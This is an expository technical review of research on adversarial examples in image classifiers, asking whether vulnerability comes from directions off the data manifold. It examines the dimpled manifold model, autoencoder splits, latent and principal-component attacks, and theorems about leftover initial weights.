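If some changes are already known to preserve the label, one can use them instead of a poor decoder. Stutz and colleagues searched for the worst combination of shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each image and trained on the result. This restored the gain in accuracy on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and beat the usual practice of applying such transformations at random. Training on random changes to the code or the pixels was not effective either, so the search for the worst case seems to matter.

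On-manifold training made the networks more accurate and harder to fool along the manifold, but ordinary attacks fooled them off the manifold about as often as before. This may be the study's most useful result for the off-manifold hypothesis, because it comes from an intervention. A lack of on-manifold robustness is therefore not the main reason the networks are vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Combining on-manifold and ordinary adversarial training gave better accuracy than ordinary adversarial training alone, but less robustness.

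### When the decoder is wrong about the label

Stutz and colleagues report that most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA are not very realistic, and that even on FONTS the learned decoder sometimes produced a misshapen letter that is not on the true manifold. They attribute the weaker link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks on Fashion-MNIST to the same problem. That is plausible, but it also means that some of the "on-manifold" errors on real data are probably off the manifold. Attacks on the latent codes of larger generative models, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have the same problem.

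With class-specific decoders, each generated image is assigned the label of its decoder's class. But training doesn't prevent a decoder for 4s from producing an image that most people would read as a 9, and a classifier that labeled it 9 would then count as fooled. The risk is greater with a single decoder for all classes, which Stutz and colleagues also tried. They cut the budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the labels fixed, but some of the attacked digits still crossed into another class. Training on these examples gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training, as one would expect from wrong labels.

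Kindermans and Staats object to giving each class its own manifold. A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable, so the real manifolds of these digits touch or overlap. Separating them removes the true boundary between the classes from the code space, so nobody can measure how far an error is from that boundary, which was possible for Squiggles. This distance can't be measured for FONTS either, although its manifold is known and a rotated and sheared letter might look like a different one to a reader. Asking people to label a few hundred of the attacked letters and digits would show how many of the on-manifold errors a person would not make.

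## Splitting attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an autoencoder

Stutz and colleagues found that attacked digits and letters ended up far from the manifold, but random noise would have put them almost as far away. Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel explicitly compared attacks with random vectors in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They used autoencoders to split attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) into tangent and normal parts, and took the results as support for a new account of how training shapes a decision boundary.

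### A boundary that lies along the manifold

In the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary lies almost on top of the data manifold. Suppose the manifold is a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of red and blue training examples scattered over it. The boundary is then a second sheet that passes just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than a vertical wall that winds between them, as one might expect. Everything above the boundary is classified as red and everything below it as blue.

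According to the model, training produces this shape in two phases. If the untrained boundary passes well above the manifold in some region, the network classifies all the examples there as blue, so only the red ones pull the boundary down. If the boundary starts below the manifold, the blue examples pull it up. Either way, it moves quickly towards the manifold in what Shamir and colleagues call the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase, it bends slightly to put each cluster on the correct side. Very shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, and a gently bent boundary is easier to learn. The model therefore predicts large gradients that point roughly along the normal directions.

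An attacker can then change the answer with a short vertical step instead of crossing the sheet to the other class. Such a step has nothing to do with what the other class looks like, which would explain why most adversarial perturbations look like noise. But how a perturbation looks also depends on the norm. Shamir and colleagues point out that an attack under an L-infinity budget changes faint background pixels as much as important ones, whereas their L2 attacks on ImageNet produced perturbations that followed the outline of the object.

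The model also implies that if adversarial training shifts the training images vertically, the boundary needs deeper dimples and sharper turns to keep them on the correct side. It may then miss some small clusters, which would reduce accuracy. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest path across the boundary has a larger tangent part, which agrees with Kim, Seo and Jeon's finding that stronger adversarial training brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

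The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is harder to explain. The first version of the paper calls it the main remaining mystery and expresses the hope that the common shape of the image manifold will explain it. The picture of a sheet in a box hides the difficulty because a sheet has only one normal direction, so two networks can't be vulnerable in different ones.

### A geometric reading of the wrong-label experiment

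Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class, and it still classified many clean images correctly. The dimpled manifold model explains this without non-robust features. Suppose the attacked network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images and ε above all the others. To make that network give wrong answers with some confidence, the attacker moves every cat image down by 2ε and every other image up by 2ε. The new network learns that the lowered cats are not cats, so its boundary has to pass above them. If it also keeps a distance of ε, it passes ε below the cats' original position, where the attacked network's boundary was. Clean cat images lie above this boundary, so the new network labels them correctly.

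This works only if the second network's dimples are shallower than 2ε. If they were deeper, its boundary would also pass above the clean cats and mislabel them. One could test this by repeating the experiment with progressively smaller perturbations to see whether accuracy collapses once the perturbations are smaller than the dimples.

The reading also conflicts with the accuracy results. When the target labels followed a fixed rule, the second network was less than half as accurate as an ordinarily trained one. If the two boundaries nearly coincide, the two networks should be about equally accurate, and Shamir and colleagues originally wrote that they are.

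Shamir and colleagues do not think their explanation necessarily contradicts the one based on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that adversarial vulnerability can also come from high dimensionality. One measurable difference between the two explanations is that non-robust features vary among clean images, whereas height above the sheet is the same for all of them.

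### Does the boundary move in two phases?

In the simplest experiments, the data lay on a line in a plane or on a flat sheet in a three-dimensional box. Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and plotted its boundary. The boundary came very close to the manifold within the first few epochs and then bent around the examples, as the model predicts.

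The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier can't be plotted in this way, so Shamir and colleagues merged the ten classes into two and measured the boundary's average distance from 100 random training images after each epoch. The distance fell during the first epochs and then stayed roughly level.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, had already tracked the same distance on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the boundary this implies. Their results fit the two phases only partly:

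- Before training, the boundary was already very close to the images. An untrained network gives all classes similar scores, so a small change can probably tip the balance.
- After the first epoch, the boundary had jumped away.
- It then approached the images again, fast at first, and was still getting closer late in training, when the error rates barely changed.

Shamir and colleagues started measuring after the first epoch, so they would have missed the initial jump. Both groups saw the boundary approach the images in the early epochs, but only Mickisch and colleagues saw it keep approaching later. A boundary that starts close to the images and first retreats also doesn't fit the clinging story.

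Mickisch and colleagues also found that adversarial training largely prevented the decision boundary from moving closer to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 distance to the boundary was nearly twice as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. They doubted that overfitting caused the boundary to move closer, because it did so while test error was still falling, and it was no closer to test images than to training images.

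These distances measure how far each image is from the nearest error in any direction, so they don't show that the boundary lies *along* the manifold. A boundary that approached the images through tangent directions would give the same curves. Measuring the tangent and normal distances separately after every epoch would be more informative.

### The splits

Shamir and colleagues measured the tangent and normal distances for a trained network. Their MNIST autoencoder covered all ten digits, but the one for CIFAR-10 covered only planes and cars, and the one for ImageNet only goldfish and white sharks. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so the ImageNet autoencoder had at most 2,600 images to learn from, fewer than the 3,584 numbers in its code.

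The classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each attacked image, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of the perturbation by the length of its tangent part. They also ran attacks restricted to tangent or normal directions and recorded the L2 distance at which each first succeeded. They then added only the tangent part of an ordinary perturbation and measured how much of the change in the classifier's scores remained.

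| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Code length (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Perturbation length ÷ tangent length | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same for a random vector, √(n/k) | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Distance, tangent directions only | 3.68 (364%) | 1.87 (623%) | 0.849 (570%) |
| Distance, normal directions only | 1.05 (103%) | 0.305 (101%) | 0.152 (102%) |
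| Effect of the tangent part alone | 8% | 4% | 2% |

An attacker confined to the tangent space has to move an image four to six times as far as an unrestricted attacker, while one confined to the normal space has to move it only slightly farther. Shamir and colleagues conclude that the normal part of the perturbation was mainly responsible for changing the networks' answers.

The tangent parts also looked meaningful. When an attack changed an 8 into a 2, the tangent part darkened the segments that close the two loops of the 8. When an attack changed a plane into a bird, the tangent part was bird-shaped and bird-coloured. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every tangent vector is a combination of changes that the decoder can make to an image, and a decoder trained on digits mostly adds and removes strokes. Projecting random noise onto the tangent space would have been a useful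 control. One of the tangent-only attacks on MNIST also turned a 7 into something that a person would read as a 9. The correct label had changed, so this was not an adversarial example, and some of the tangent distances may be distances to a real change of class.

### One ratio behind all three results

If the classifier is roughly linear over such short distances, the restricted attacks and the effect of the tangent part don't independently confirm the split. Shamir and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate the projections. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why the confirmation isn't independent.

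Let m be the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, and let w be the gradient of m. If m is linear, the boundary is at distance D = m/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation across it runs along −w. Let R be the perturbation's length divided by the length of its tangent part. Since the perturbation is parallel to w, the tangent part of w has length ‖w‖/R. The squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts of w sum to ‖w‖², so the normal part has length ‖w‖ · √(1 − 1/R²).

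An attacker confined to the tangent space does best by moving against the tangent part of w. The lead then falls by ‖w‖/R per unit of distance, and the attacker reaches the boundary after

m ÷ (‖w‖/R) = R · D

By the same reasoning, an attacker confined to the normal space has to move a distance of D/√(1 − 1/R²). The tangent part of the original perturbation has length D/R and lowers the lead by ‖w‖/R per unit of distance, or m/R² in total, so its share of the effect is 1/R².

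The next table compares the measurements with the values these formulas give for the measured R. The last column shows the values they give for a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, for which R = √(n/k).

| | Measured | Calculated from R | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-only distance, MNIST | 364% | 368% | 700% |
| Tangent-only distance, CIFAR-10 | 623% | 559% | 490% |
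| Tangent-only distance, ImageNet | 570% | 550% | 648% |
| Normal-only distance, MNIST | 103% | 104% | 101% |
| Normal-only distance, CIFAR-10 | 101% | 102% | 102% |
| Normal-only distance, ImageNet | 102% | 102% | 101% |
| Effect of tangent part, MNIST | 8% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Effect of tangent part, CIFAR-10 | 4% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Effect of tangent part, ImageNet | 2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |

The agreement is good for such a crude approximation. The largest gap, in the tangent-only distance for CIFAR-10, may come from the attack's step size. According to the published settings, the attack moved 1.2 units at a time and stopped at the first error, so it could overshoot the boundary by more than half of the 1.87 units it travelled on average. The effect of the tangent part may also differ from the formula because the paper's definition adds the perturbation to the autoencoder's reconstruction, although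 the attack found that perturbation for the original image.

A curved decision boundary could also make the tangent attack travel farther than it would need to against a linear classifier. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how the boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks bend near 50 test images. On average, the boundaries bowed away from the image after ordinary training, and adversarial training made them flatter.

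Paiton and colleagues also searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and perturbations for the ordinarily trained network were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine such directions, because a perturbation can't change the answer if it is perpendicular to all nine differences between the correct class's weights and the other classes' weights. The linear formulas therefore describe the boundary only near the shortest attack. The search did not separate tangent from normal directions, but CIFAR-10 has so few tangent dimensions that most of the 50 directions are probably largely normal.

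### Numerous directions or preferred ones?

The results for random weights are awkward for the dimpled manifold model. A linear classifier that had learned nothing about the data would also have tangent-only distances of 490% to 700% and normal-only distances of 101% to 102%. On MNIST and ImageNet, it would fit the dimpled pattern better than the real networks do.

A random perturbation would have, on average, 2.0% of its squared length in the tangent space on MNIST, 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. The measured ratios correspond to tangent shares of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, though the true average shares may be somewhat higher because these figures come from averages of the ratio. The tangent share was over three times the chance value on MNIST and about 1.4 times on ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-10 attacks favoured normal directions, and only slightly. The tangent part's 4% share of the effect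 on CIFAR-10 is also practically the chance value.

Dividing each share by its number of dimensions and taking the square root gives the classifier's relative sensitivity to a typical single direction. By this measure, the MNIST network was about twice as sensitive to a tangent direction as to a normal one, the ImageNet network about 1.2 times as sensitive, and the CIFAR-10 network 0.87 times as sensitive. Normal directions account for nearly all of the perturbation because there are so many of them, and there is little evidence that the networks are more sensitive to a typical normal direction than to a tangent one.

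Shamir and colleagues recognise that only a ratio above √(n/k) indicates a preference. They suggest that MNIST falls below it because a linear classifier can separate the digits. They also point out that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees to the manifold, but this is true of nearly all random vectors as well. They further argue that the autoencoder may have more dimensions than the real manifold, which would make the true ratio higher than the measured one. But fewer dimensions would also raise the ratio for a random vector.

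Artificial data gave much stronger results. For the first version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues divided a 128-dimensional code space into two classes with a flat boundary. They used three kinds of formula to turn random codes into inputs with 3,072 coordinates, trained a network on each dataset and split a single attack step. A random vector would again have a ratio of 4.9.

| Formula | Network accuracy | Step length ÷ tangent length |
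|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Linear, then trigonometric functions | 94% | 32.8 |
| Linear, then polynomials | 93% | 18.1 |

On the two curved manifolds, the tangent share was 0.1% and 0.3%, far below the chance share of 4.2%, so these networks were much less sensitive along the manifold than away from it. This may be due as much to the manifolds' formula as to the training. Trigonometric functions can turn a short path through the code space into a long one in input space, so that the class changes very slowly per unit of distance along the manifold. For some parameters the ratio exceeded 100. It is not known whether photographs resemble these manifolds, but the ImageNet ratio of 5.5 suggests that they don't.

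The linear result is also puzzling, because the attacks stayed almost exactly within the data manifold, whereas on the flat line and the flat sheet they were almost perpendicular to it. The simpler labels may be one reason, and the network's initial weights may be another. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed et al. (2023) proved that standard training leaves two-layer ReLU networks with large gradients perpendicular to a flat data manifold, and that smaller initial weights can make the networks more robust.

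Most direct criticism of the dimpled manifold model has been informal. Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* in a June 2021 video. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" as an alternative and shared his own replication code.

### The reconstruction gap is larger than the attack

All these splits use the tangent space at the autoencoder's reconstruction x′ instead of the one at the real image x. Shamir and colleagues justify this by saying the two are as close as possible, and they include figures that show how close they are.

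| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Reported mean distance from x to x′ | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.8 |
| Largest mean distance that fits the reported squared error | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.9 |

According to the reported distances, the reconstruction is farther from the image than the adversarial example is, by a factor of 2 on MNIST, 26 on CIFAR-10 and 260 on ImageNet.

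The paper also gives mean squared errors, which contradict these distances. The CIFAR-10 error is 0.0001. If this is an average over the 3,072 coordinates, as is usual, the squared distance averages 3,072 × 0.0001, or 0.31, so the mean distance can't exceed the square root of that, 0.55. The same calculation gives the other two entries in the last row.

The larger distances are probably the right ones. They imply squared errors per coordinate of about 0.0056, 0.020 and 0.010. Dividing these by 200, 200 and 100 gives exactly the rounded values in the paper, so someone may have divided an average by the number of images in a batch a second time. (The ImageNet test set had 100 images, and 200 was the batch size for the MNIST classifier.)

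If the smaller distances are right, the MNIST reconstructions are much closer to the original images than the adversarial examples are, and the objection does not apply to MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the distance between an image and its reconstruction would still be 1.8 times the length of the adversarial perturbation, and on ImageNet it would be 26 times.

A clean photograph is farther from the autoencoder's surface than the attack moves it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is 7.88 from its reconstruction, and a perturbation of length 0.30 is perpendicular both to the surface and to the line joining the two images. The distance to the reconstruction rises to √(7.88² + 0.30²), an increase of less than 0.01. With this surface, it is hard to justify calling the clean image "on the manifold" and the attacked one "off" it.

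The gap also includes real detail, such as texture and sharp edges, that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The split assigns most of this detail to the normal part. If adversarial perturbations change it, as the non-robust features explanation allows, their true tangent share is higher than the measured one. Repeating the CIFAR-10 split with autoencoders that reproduce increasing detail could test this by showing whether the tangent share grows faster than k/n.

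## Attacks confined to latent spaces and to high-variance directions

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and that adversarial training does not account for them. It approximated the manifold in two ways, with the latent space of a generative model and with the directions in which the training images vary most. The CIFAR-10 experiment in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* suggests nearly the opposite. In that experiment, an attacker confined to tangent directions had to move an image six times as far as an unrestricted one.

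### PGD on the code

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues trained a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive the image's class label. They used PGD to attack the latent codes of test images, keeping the label fixed so that the decoder should keep producing images of the same class. MNIST codes have 10 numbers, and the attack may change them by up to 1. CIFAR-10 codes have 128 numbers, and the limit is 0.1. The pixel attacks have L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

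The ImageNet results are from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020). They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then replaced every photograph with the closest StyleGAN output they could find, and trained and tested their networks on the replacements. They limited perturbations to 4/255 in pixel space and 0.02 in latent space.

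The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Attacks used in training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
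| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | None | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Latent | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

(Xiao and colleagues print 0.03% instead of 0.25%, but in Lin and colleagues' results that figure belongs to a different network, trained on single-step latent attacks.)

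Adversarial training on one kind of attack does not protect against the other. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a model trained on both kinds roughly matches the better of the two models trained on only one kind, whichever attack is used. On ImageNet, it does seven points worse than the better model against latent attacks.

The gap between 50.18% and 8.51% is not strong evidence that latent attacks are more powerful, because a network resists the attack it trained on, and the gap is reversed for latent-trained networks. Ordinary networks allow a fairer comparison. On these, latent PGD reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (to 0.34%, against 7.31% for pixel PGD, on the latter), while pixel PGD reduced it more on MNIST and slightly more on ImageNet.

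### Large pixel changes and bad decoding

Even the CIFAR results may have little to do with the manifold. Xiao and colleagues concede that a latent attack can end up far from the original image in pixel space. On MNIST, if the limit of 1 applies to each coordinate, as is usual for this kind of PGD, a code can move by up to √10, or about 3.2, which is also the typical distance of a code from the centre of the latent space. Stutz and colleagues allowed less than a third of that distance, and they found on-manifold errors much harder to produce than ordinary ones.

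The switch from photographs to decoded images may also cause errors by itself. The paper's results table doesn't include accuracy on unattacked decoded images, which would test this. Lin and colleagues' results give an idea of how much such a switch can matter: their ordinary network, trained on StyleGAN images, scored 74.72% on new StyleGAN images but 67.21% on the original photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier was instead trained on photographs and tested on decoded images, which came from a much worse generator. Xiao and colleagues say that their VAE models CIFAR-10 poorly and that small changes to a code blur the decoded image.

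The accuracy of the latent-trained networks gives two more reasons for doubt:

- On CIFAR-10, latent training reduced clean accuracy by 13 points, and on CIFAR-100 by 22. Correctly labelled images from the true manifold should have helped, as on-manifold training did for Stutz and colleagues and for Lin and colleagues.
- On MNIST, the latent-trained network classified 99.66% of digits correctly under a single-step latent attack, but only 98.63% of clean digits. An attack that makes digits *easier* to recognise is odd. The decoder knows the correct label, so it may draw a clear 4 even when the original 4 was ambiguous.

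Lin and colleagues' own experiment avoids the decoding problem because every clean test image is already a StyleGAN output. Latent PGD still cut accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26%, which is good evidence that a classifier can make many errors on a generator's manifold. The attack didn't limit the pixel change, so the result isn't evidence that these errors are closer to the clean images in pixel space than off-manifold errors are. A single generator also produced all ten classes, so the attack may have changed the true class of some images.

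### PGD on principal components

Xiao and colleagues' second attack is better controlled. They applied PCA to the training images of each class, which gives 3,072 perpendicular directions for CIFAR-10, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then ran PGD with perturbations restricted to either the top or the bottom directions.

If the rows of a matrix A are the chosen components, the perturbation is δ = Aᵀη, where η holds one coefficient per component. The components are perpendicular unit vectors, so δ and η have the same L2 length, and an L2 limit on the coefficients is the same limit in pixel space. The attacker adds δ to the original photograph, so the attack needs no decoder.

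The attack reduced an ordinary Wide-ResNet-28's accuracy to 12% when restricted to the top 500 components and to 22% when restricted to the bottom 500. With all 3,072 components, which is the same as unrestricted PGD, it reduced accuracy to 5.27%. Xiao and colleagues count the top components as on-manifold and the bottom ones as off-manifold, and conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger.

For the adversarially trained network, the paper's text contradicts its own heading, which is that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. It gives 58.74% accuracy under attacks restricted to the *bottom* 1,000 components and 66.43% under attacks restricted to the top 1,000. "Top" and "bottom" were probably swapped, since the rest of the argument depends on the top components doing more damage. The clean accuracies, 95.71% for the adversarially trained network and 92.14% for the ordinary one, also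 look swapped. The adversarially trained network also reportedly kept 73.22% accuracy under unrestricted PGD, more than under either restricted attack. With equal budgets this should be impossible, because an unrestricted attacker can use any perturbation that a restricted one can. I would not use this comparison as evidence for or against on-manifold attacks being more successful.

The ordinary network's figures of 12% and 22% are more reliable. But the manifold has an estimated 9 to 32 dimensions, and even the dimpled manifold experiment used only 128 code coordinates, so by any of these counts most of the top 500 components are not manifold directions.

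A high-variance direction is not necessarily tangent to the data manifold. Data on a circle have one intrinsic dimension but two principal components with equal variance, and at every point some combination of the two is normal to the circle. High-variance directions can also be irrelevant to the classes. In an example from Mouton (2024), *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and all the others are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The top principal components are then almost pure noise, and a good classifier ignores them.

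### What the Gaussian theorems prove

Xiao and colleagues support their experiments with theorems about an artificial problem. Its two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and have the same variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components. If only q of these variances are above zero, each class lies on a flat q-dimensional manifold. Training fits the means and variances by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is high for points that are improbable under the fitted distribution. The attacker tries to raise the same loss.

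A latent attack raises the average loss by

(q/2) · [(1 + 1/(L − 1))² − 1]

where L is a penalty on the size of the perturbation, so a larger L means a smaller budget. On-manifold attacks therefore do some harm, and more of it in more dimensions. (For small budgets the formula gives about q/L, although the paper states the rate as q/L².) For an unrestricted pixel attack, the increase is infinite, because the fitted distribution gives zero probability to any point off the manifold.

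Adversarial training against pixel attacks changes each fitted variance from λ to

λ · [1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))]

With L = 1, a variance of 100 grows by 2%, while a variance of 0.01 grows about 110-fold. Training against latent attacks instead multiplies all the manifold's variances by the same factor, so the largest ones grow most in absolute terms. Both results are for a simplified problem in which the budget applies on average over the data.

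In this sense, adversarial training neglects high-variance directions. But the attacker in these theorems tries to make points improbable, not to get them misclassified. Suppose the class means are at +3 and −3 on a line. The attack moves a point in the +3 class from 4 towards 5, where it is less probable but even more clearly in the right class. The theorems therefore don't prove that a classifier makes errors in the neglected directions. An infinite loss off the manifold is also closer to the off-manifold hypothesis than to an argument against it.

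The neglect may even be how adversarial training helps. The classifier in this problem weights each component by its mean divided by its fitted variance, so inflating a tiny variance 110-fold cuts that component's weight by the same factor. The classifier then relies mostly on high-variance components, and attacks must use them to succeed. Real networks seem to behave similarly. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes robust networks' gradients as aligned with a small set of principal variations, and reports that forcing this alignment made networks more robust to gradient-based attacks.

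Xiao and colleagues checked the theorems on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by computing the variances of attacked images. Pixel attacks on adversarially trained networks increased the smallest variances, and latent attacks on latent-trained networks increased the largest. The first result is weak evidence, because random noise of ±8/255 per coordinate also adds about 0.001 to every variance, which is noticeable only where the variance was already tiny.

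Their practical advice is to pay more attention to on-manifold examples in training. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) suggests the opposite. It compared adversarial training that protected components in proportion to their variance, in inverse proportion to it, or all equally. Inverse and equal protection appeared to work well.

### Danger per direction and danger in total

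The results of the principal-component attacks and the autoencoder splits seem to conflict about where networks are weak because they measure different things. Xiao and colleagues gave both attackers 500 directions, so their experiment compares how dangerous a typical direction is in each set. In the autoencoder experiment on CIFAR-10, one attacker had 128 directions and the other had the remaining 2,944, so the result also depends on how many directions each attacker had.

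If the decision boundary is roughly flat, an attacker with k directions reaches it after a distance proportional to

1 / (s√k)

where s is the classifier's typical sensitivity to one of those directions (the root mean square of the gradient's components). Suppose CIFAR-10 has 32 high-variance manifold directions, each three times as sensitive as each of the other 3,040. For the manifold directions, s√k is 3 × √32, or 17. For the others it is √3,040, or 55. The off-manifold attacker needs less than a third of the distance, even though every one of its directions is individually less dangerous. To make the two attackers equal, each manifold direction would have to be almost ten times as sensitive as each of the others.

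In the same example, the unrestricted attack has a tangent share of 8.7%, over eight times the chance share, but is still 91% normal, so both sides could cite it. It is also compatible with the finding of Li, Cheng and colleagues that classifiers' gradients have components roughly perpendicular to the tangent space.

In real networks, sensitivity doesn't simply fall with variance. When Mouton divided adversarial perturbations among the principal components, the top components contributed very little, and the largest individual contributions came from the middle ones. Attacks confined to a few top components reached the decision boundary only with obvious changes, such as blacking out parts of a photograph or adding a faint shoe over a pair of trousers. The top 500 components in Xiao and colleagues' experiment probably include some of these sensitive middle directions, which could explain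 why attacking them did more damage than attacking the bottom 500. An attack confined to 500 random directions would have been a useful baseline.

Low-variance directions also do more damage when an attack combines many of them. Mouton's searches used ten neighbouring components at a time and had difficulty reaching the decision boundary past about the thousandth component. Yet perturbing the bottom 500 components together reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ordinary network to 22%. The networks and attacks differed, but the results are consistent with many small sensitivities adding up.

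Xiao and colleagues also tried larger sets of up to 3,000 components and report that accuracy approaches the unrestricted attack's 5.27% as the set grows. The bottom 3,000 exclude only the 72 directions with the most variance, but 72 is still more than twice the highest usual estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension. An attack that avoids those 72 directions apparently reduces accuracy almost as much as an unrestricted one.

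## The gap between data dimension and input dimension as a cause

The thousands of directions normal to the data manifold can make a network vulnerable only if the network responds to them. According to one theorem, this response comes from the network's random initial weights, while another traces it to patterns the network learns from the data. A more recent study measures how much of the input space a network assigns to each class, including regions without data.

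### Weights that training never changes

Melamed et al. analysed a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Gradient descent adjusts the weight vectors wᵢ but not the output weights uᵢ. All training inputs lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space.

For a training input x with label y (+1 or −1), the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

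L′ · y · uᵢ · sᵢ · x

where L′ is the slope of the loss, and sᵢ is 1 if unit i is active on x and 0 otherwise. Everything in front of x is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of x and lies in the data subspace. Sums of such gradients lie there too. A training step therefore can't change the part of wᵢ that is perpendicular to the subspace, and that part keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

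Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and a unit starts with the weights (0.2, 0.7). Training may change the first weight to 3, but the second stays at 0.7. The second weight doesn't affect test accuracy on clean inputs, because their second coordinate is zero. But an attacker who moves an input up by 1 changes the unit's weighted sum by 0.7.

With the usual initialisation, each starting weight has a variance of 1/n. If a of the m units are active at a point in the subspace, the normal part of the gradient of N at that point has a length of at least

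√( (a/m) · (n − k)/(2n) )

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16). For n = 3,072, k = 128 and half the units active, this is 0.49. A perpendicular step of length 2 would then change the output by about 1, if the gradient stayed the same along the way. An image whose coordinates are all around 1 has a length of 55, so the step is short by comparison. But 0.49 is the total over 2,944 normal directions, or about 0.009 for a typical one. The theorem does not say whether the network is more sensitive to a typical normal direction than to a typical tangent one.

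A second theorem constructs a perturbation that changes the answer. The perturbation adds the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors with a negative uᵢ and subtracts those with a positive uᵢ. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own contribution. Moving in this direction therefore raises the input to the units that push the output down and lowers the input to those that push it up. The same direction works for every point in the subspace, with only the sign and length changing.

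The direction comes from the random starting weights, so a network with different starting weights would have an unrelated direction. The theorem can explain why one perturbation fools a network on many images, but not why perturbations transfer to other networks.

The second theorem also requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1) · ln(m²n). For CIFAR-10, this allows at most eight hidden units. If two of the eight are usable for the attack, the theorem guarantees a perturbation no longer than about 46 times the network's output. For an output of 1, that is almost the length of the image vector. Melamed et al. call the width condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the constants are probably loose as well. Still, the theorem alone gives little information about networks of a realistic size.

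### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should help. Melamed et al. prove that the normal part of the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. Reducing the variance from 1/n to 1/(2n²) limits that part to 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, has the same effect more gradually. Each step multiplies the perpendicular parts of the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values in one of their small experiments, these parts halve about every 6,900 steps.

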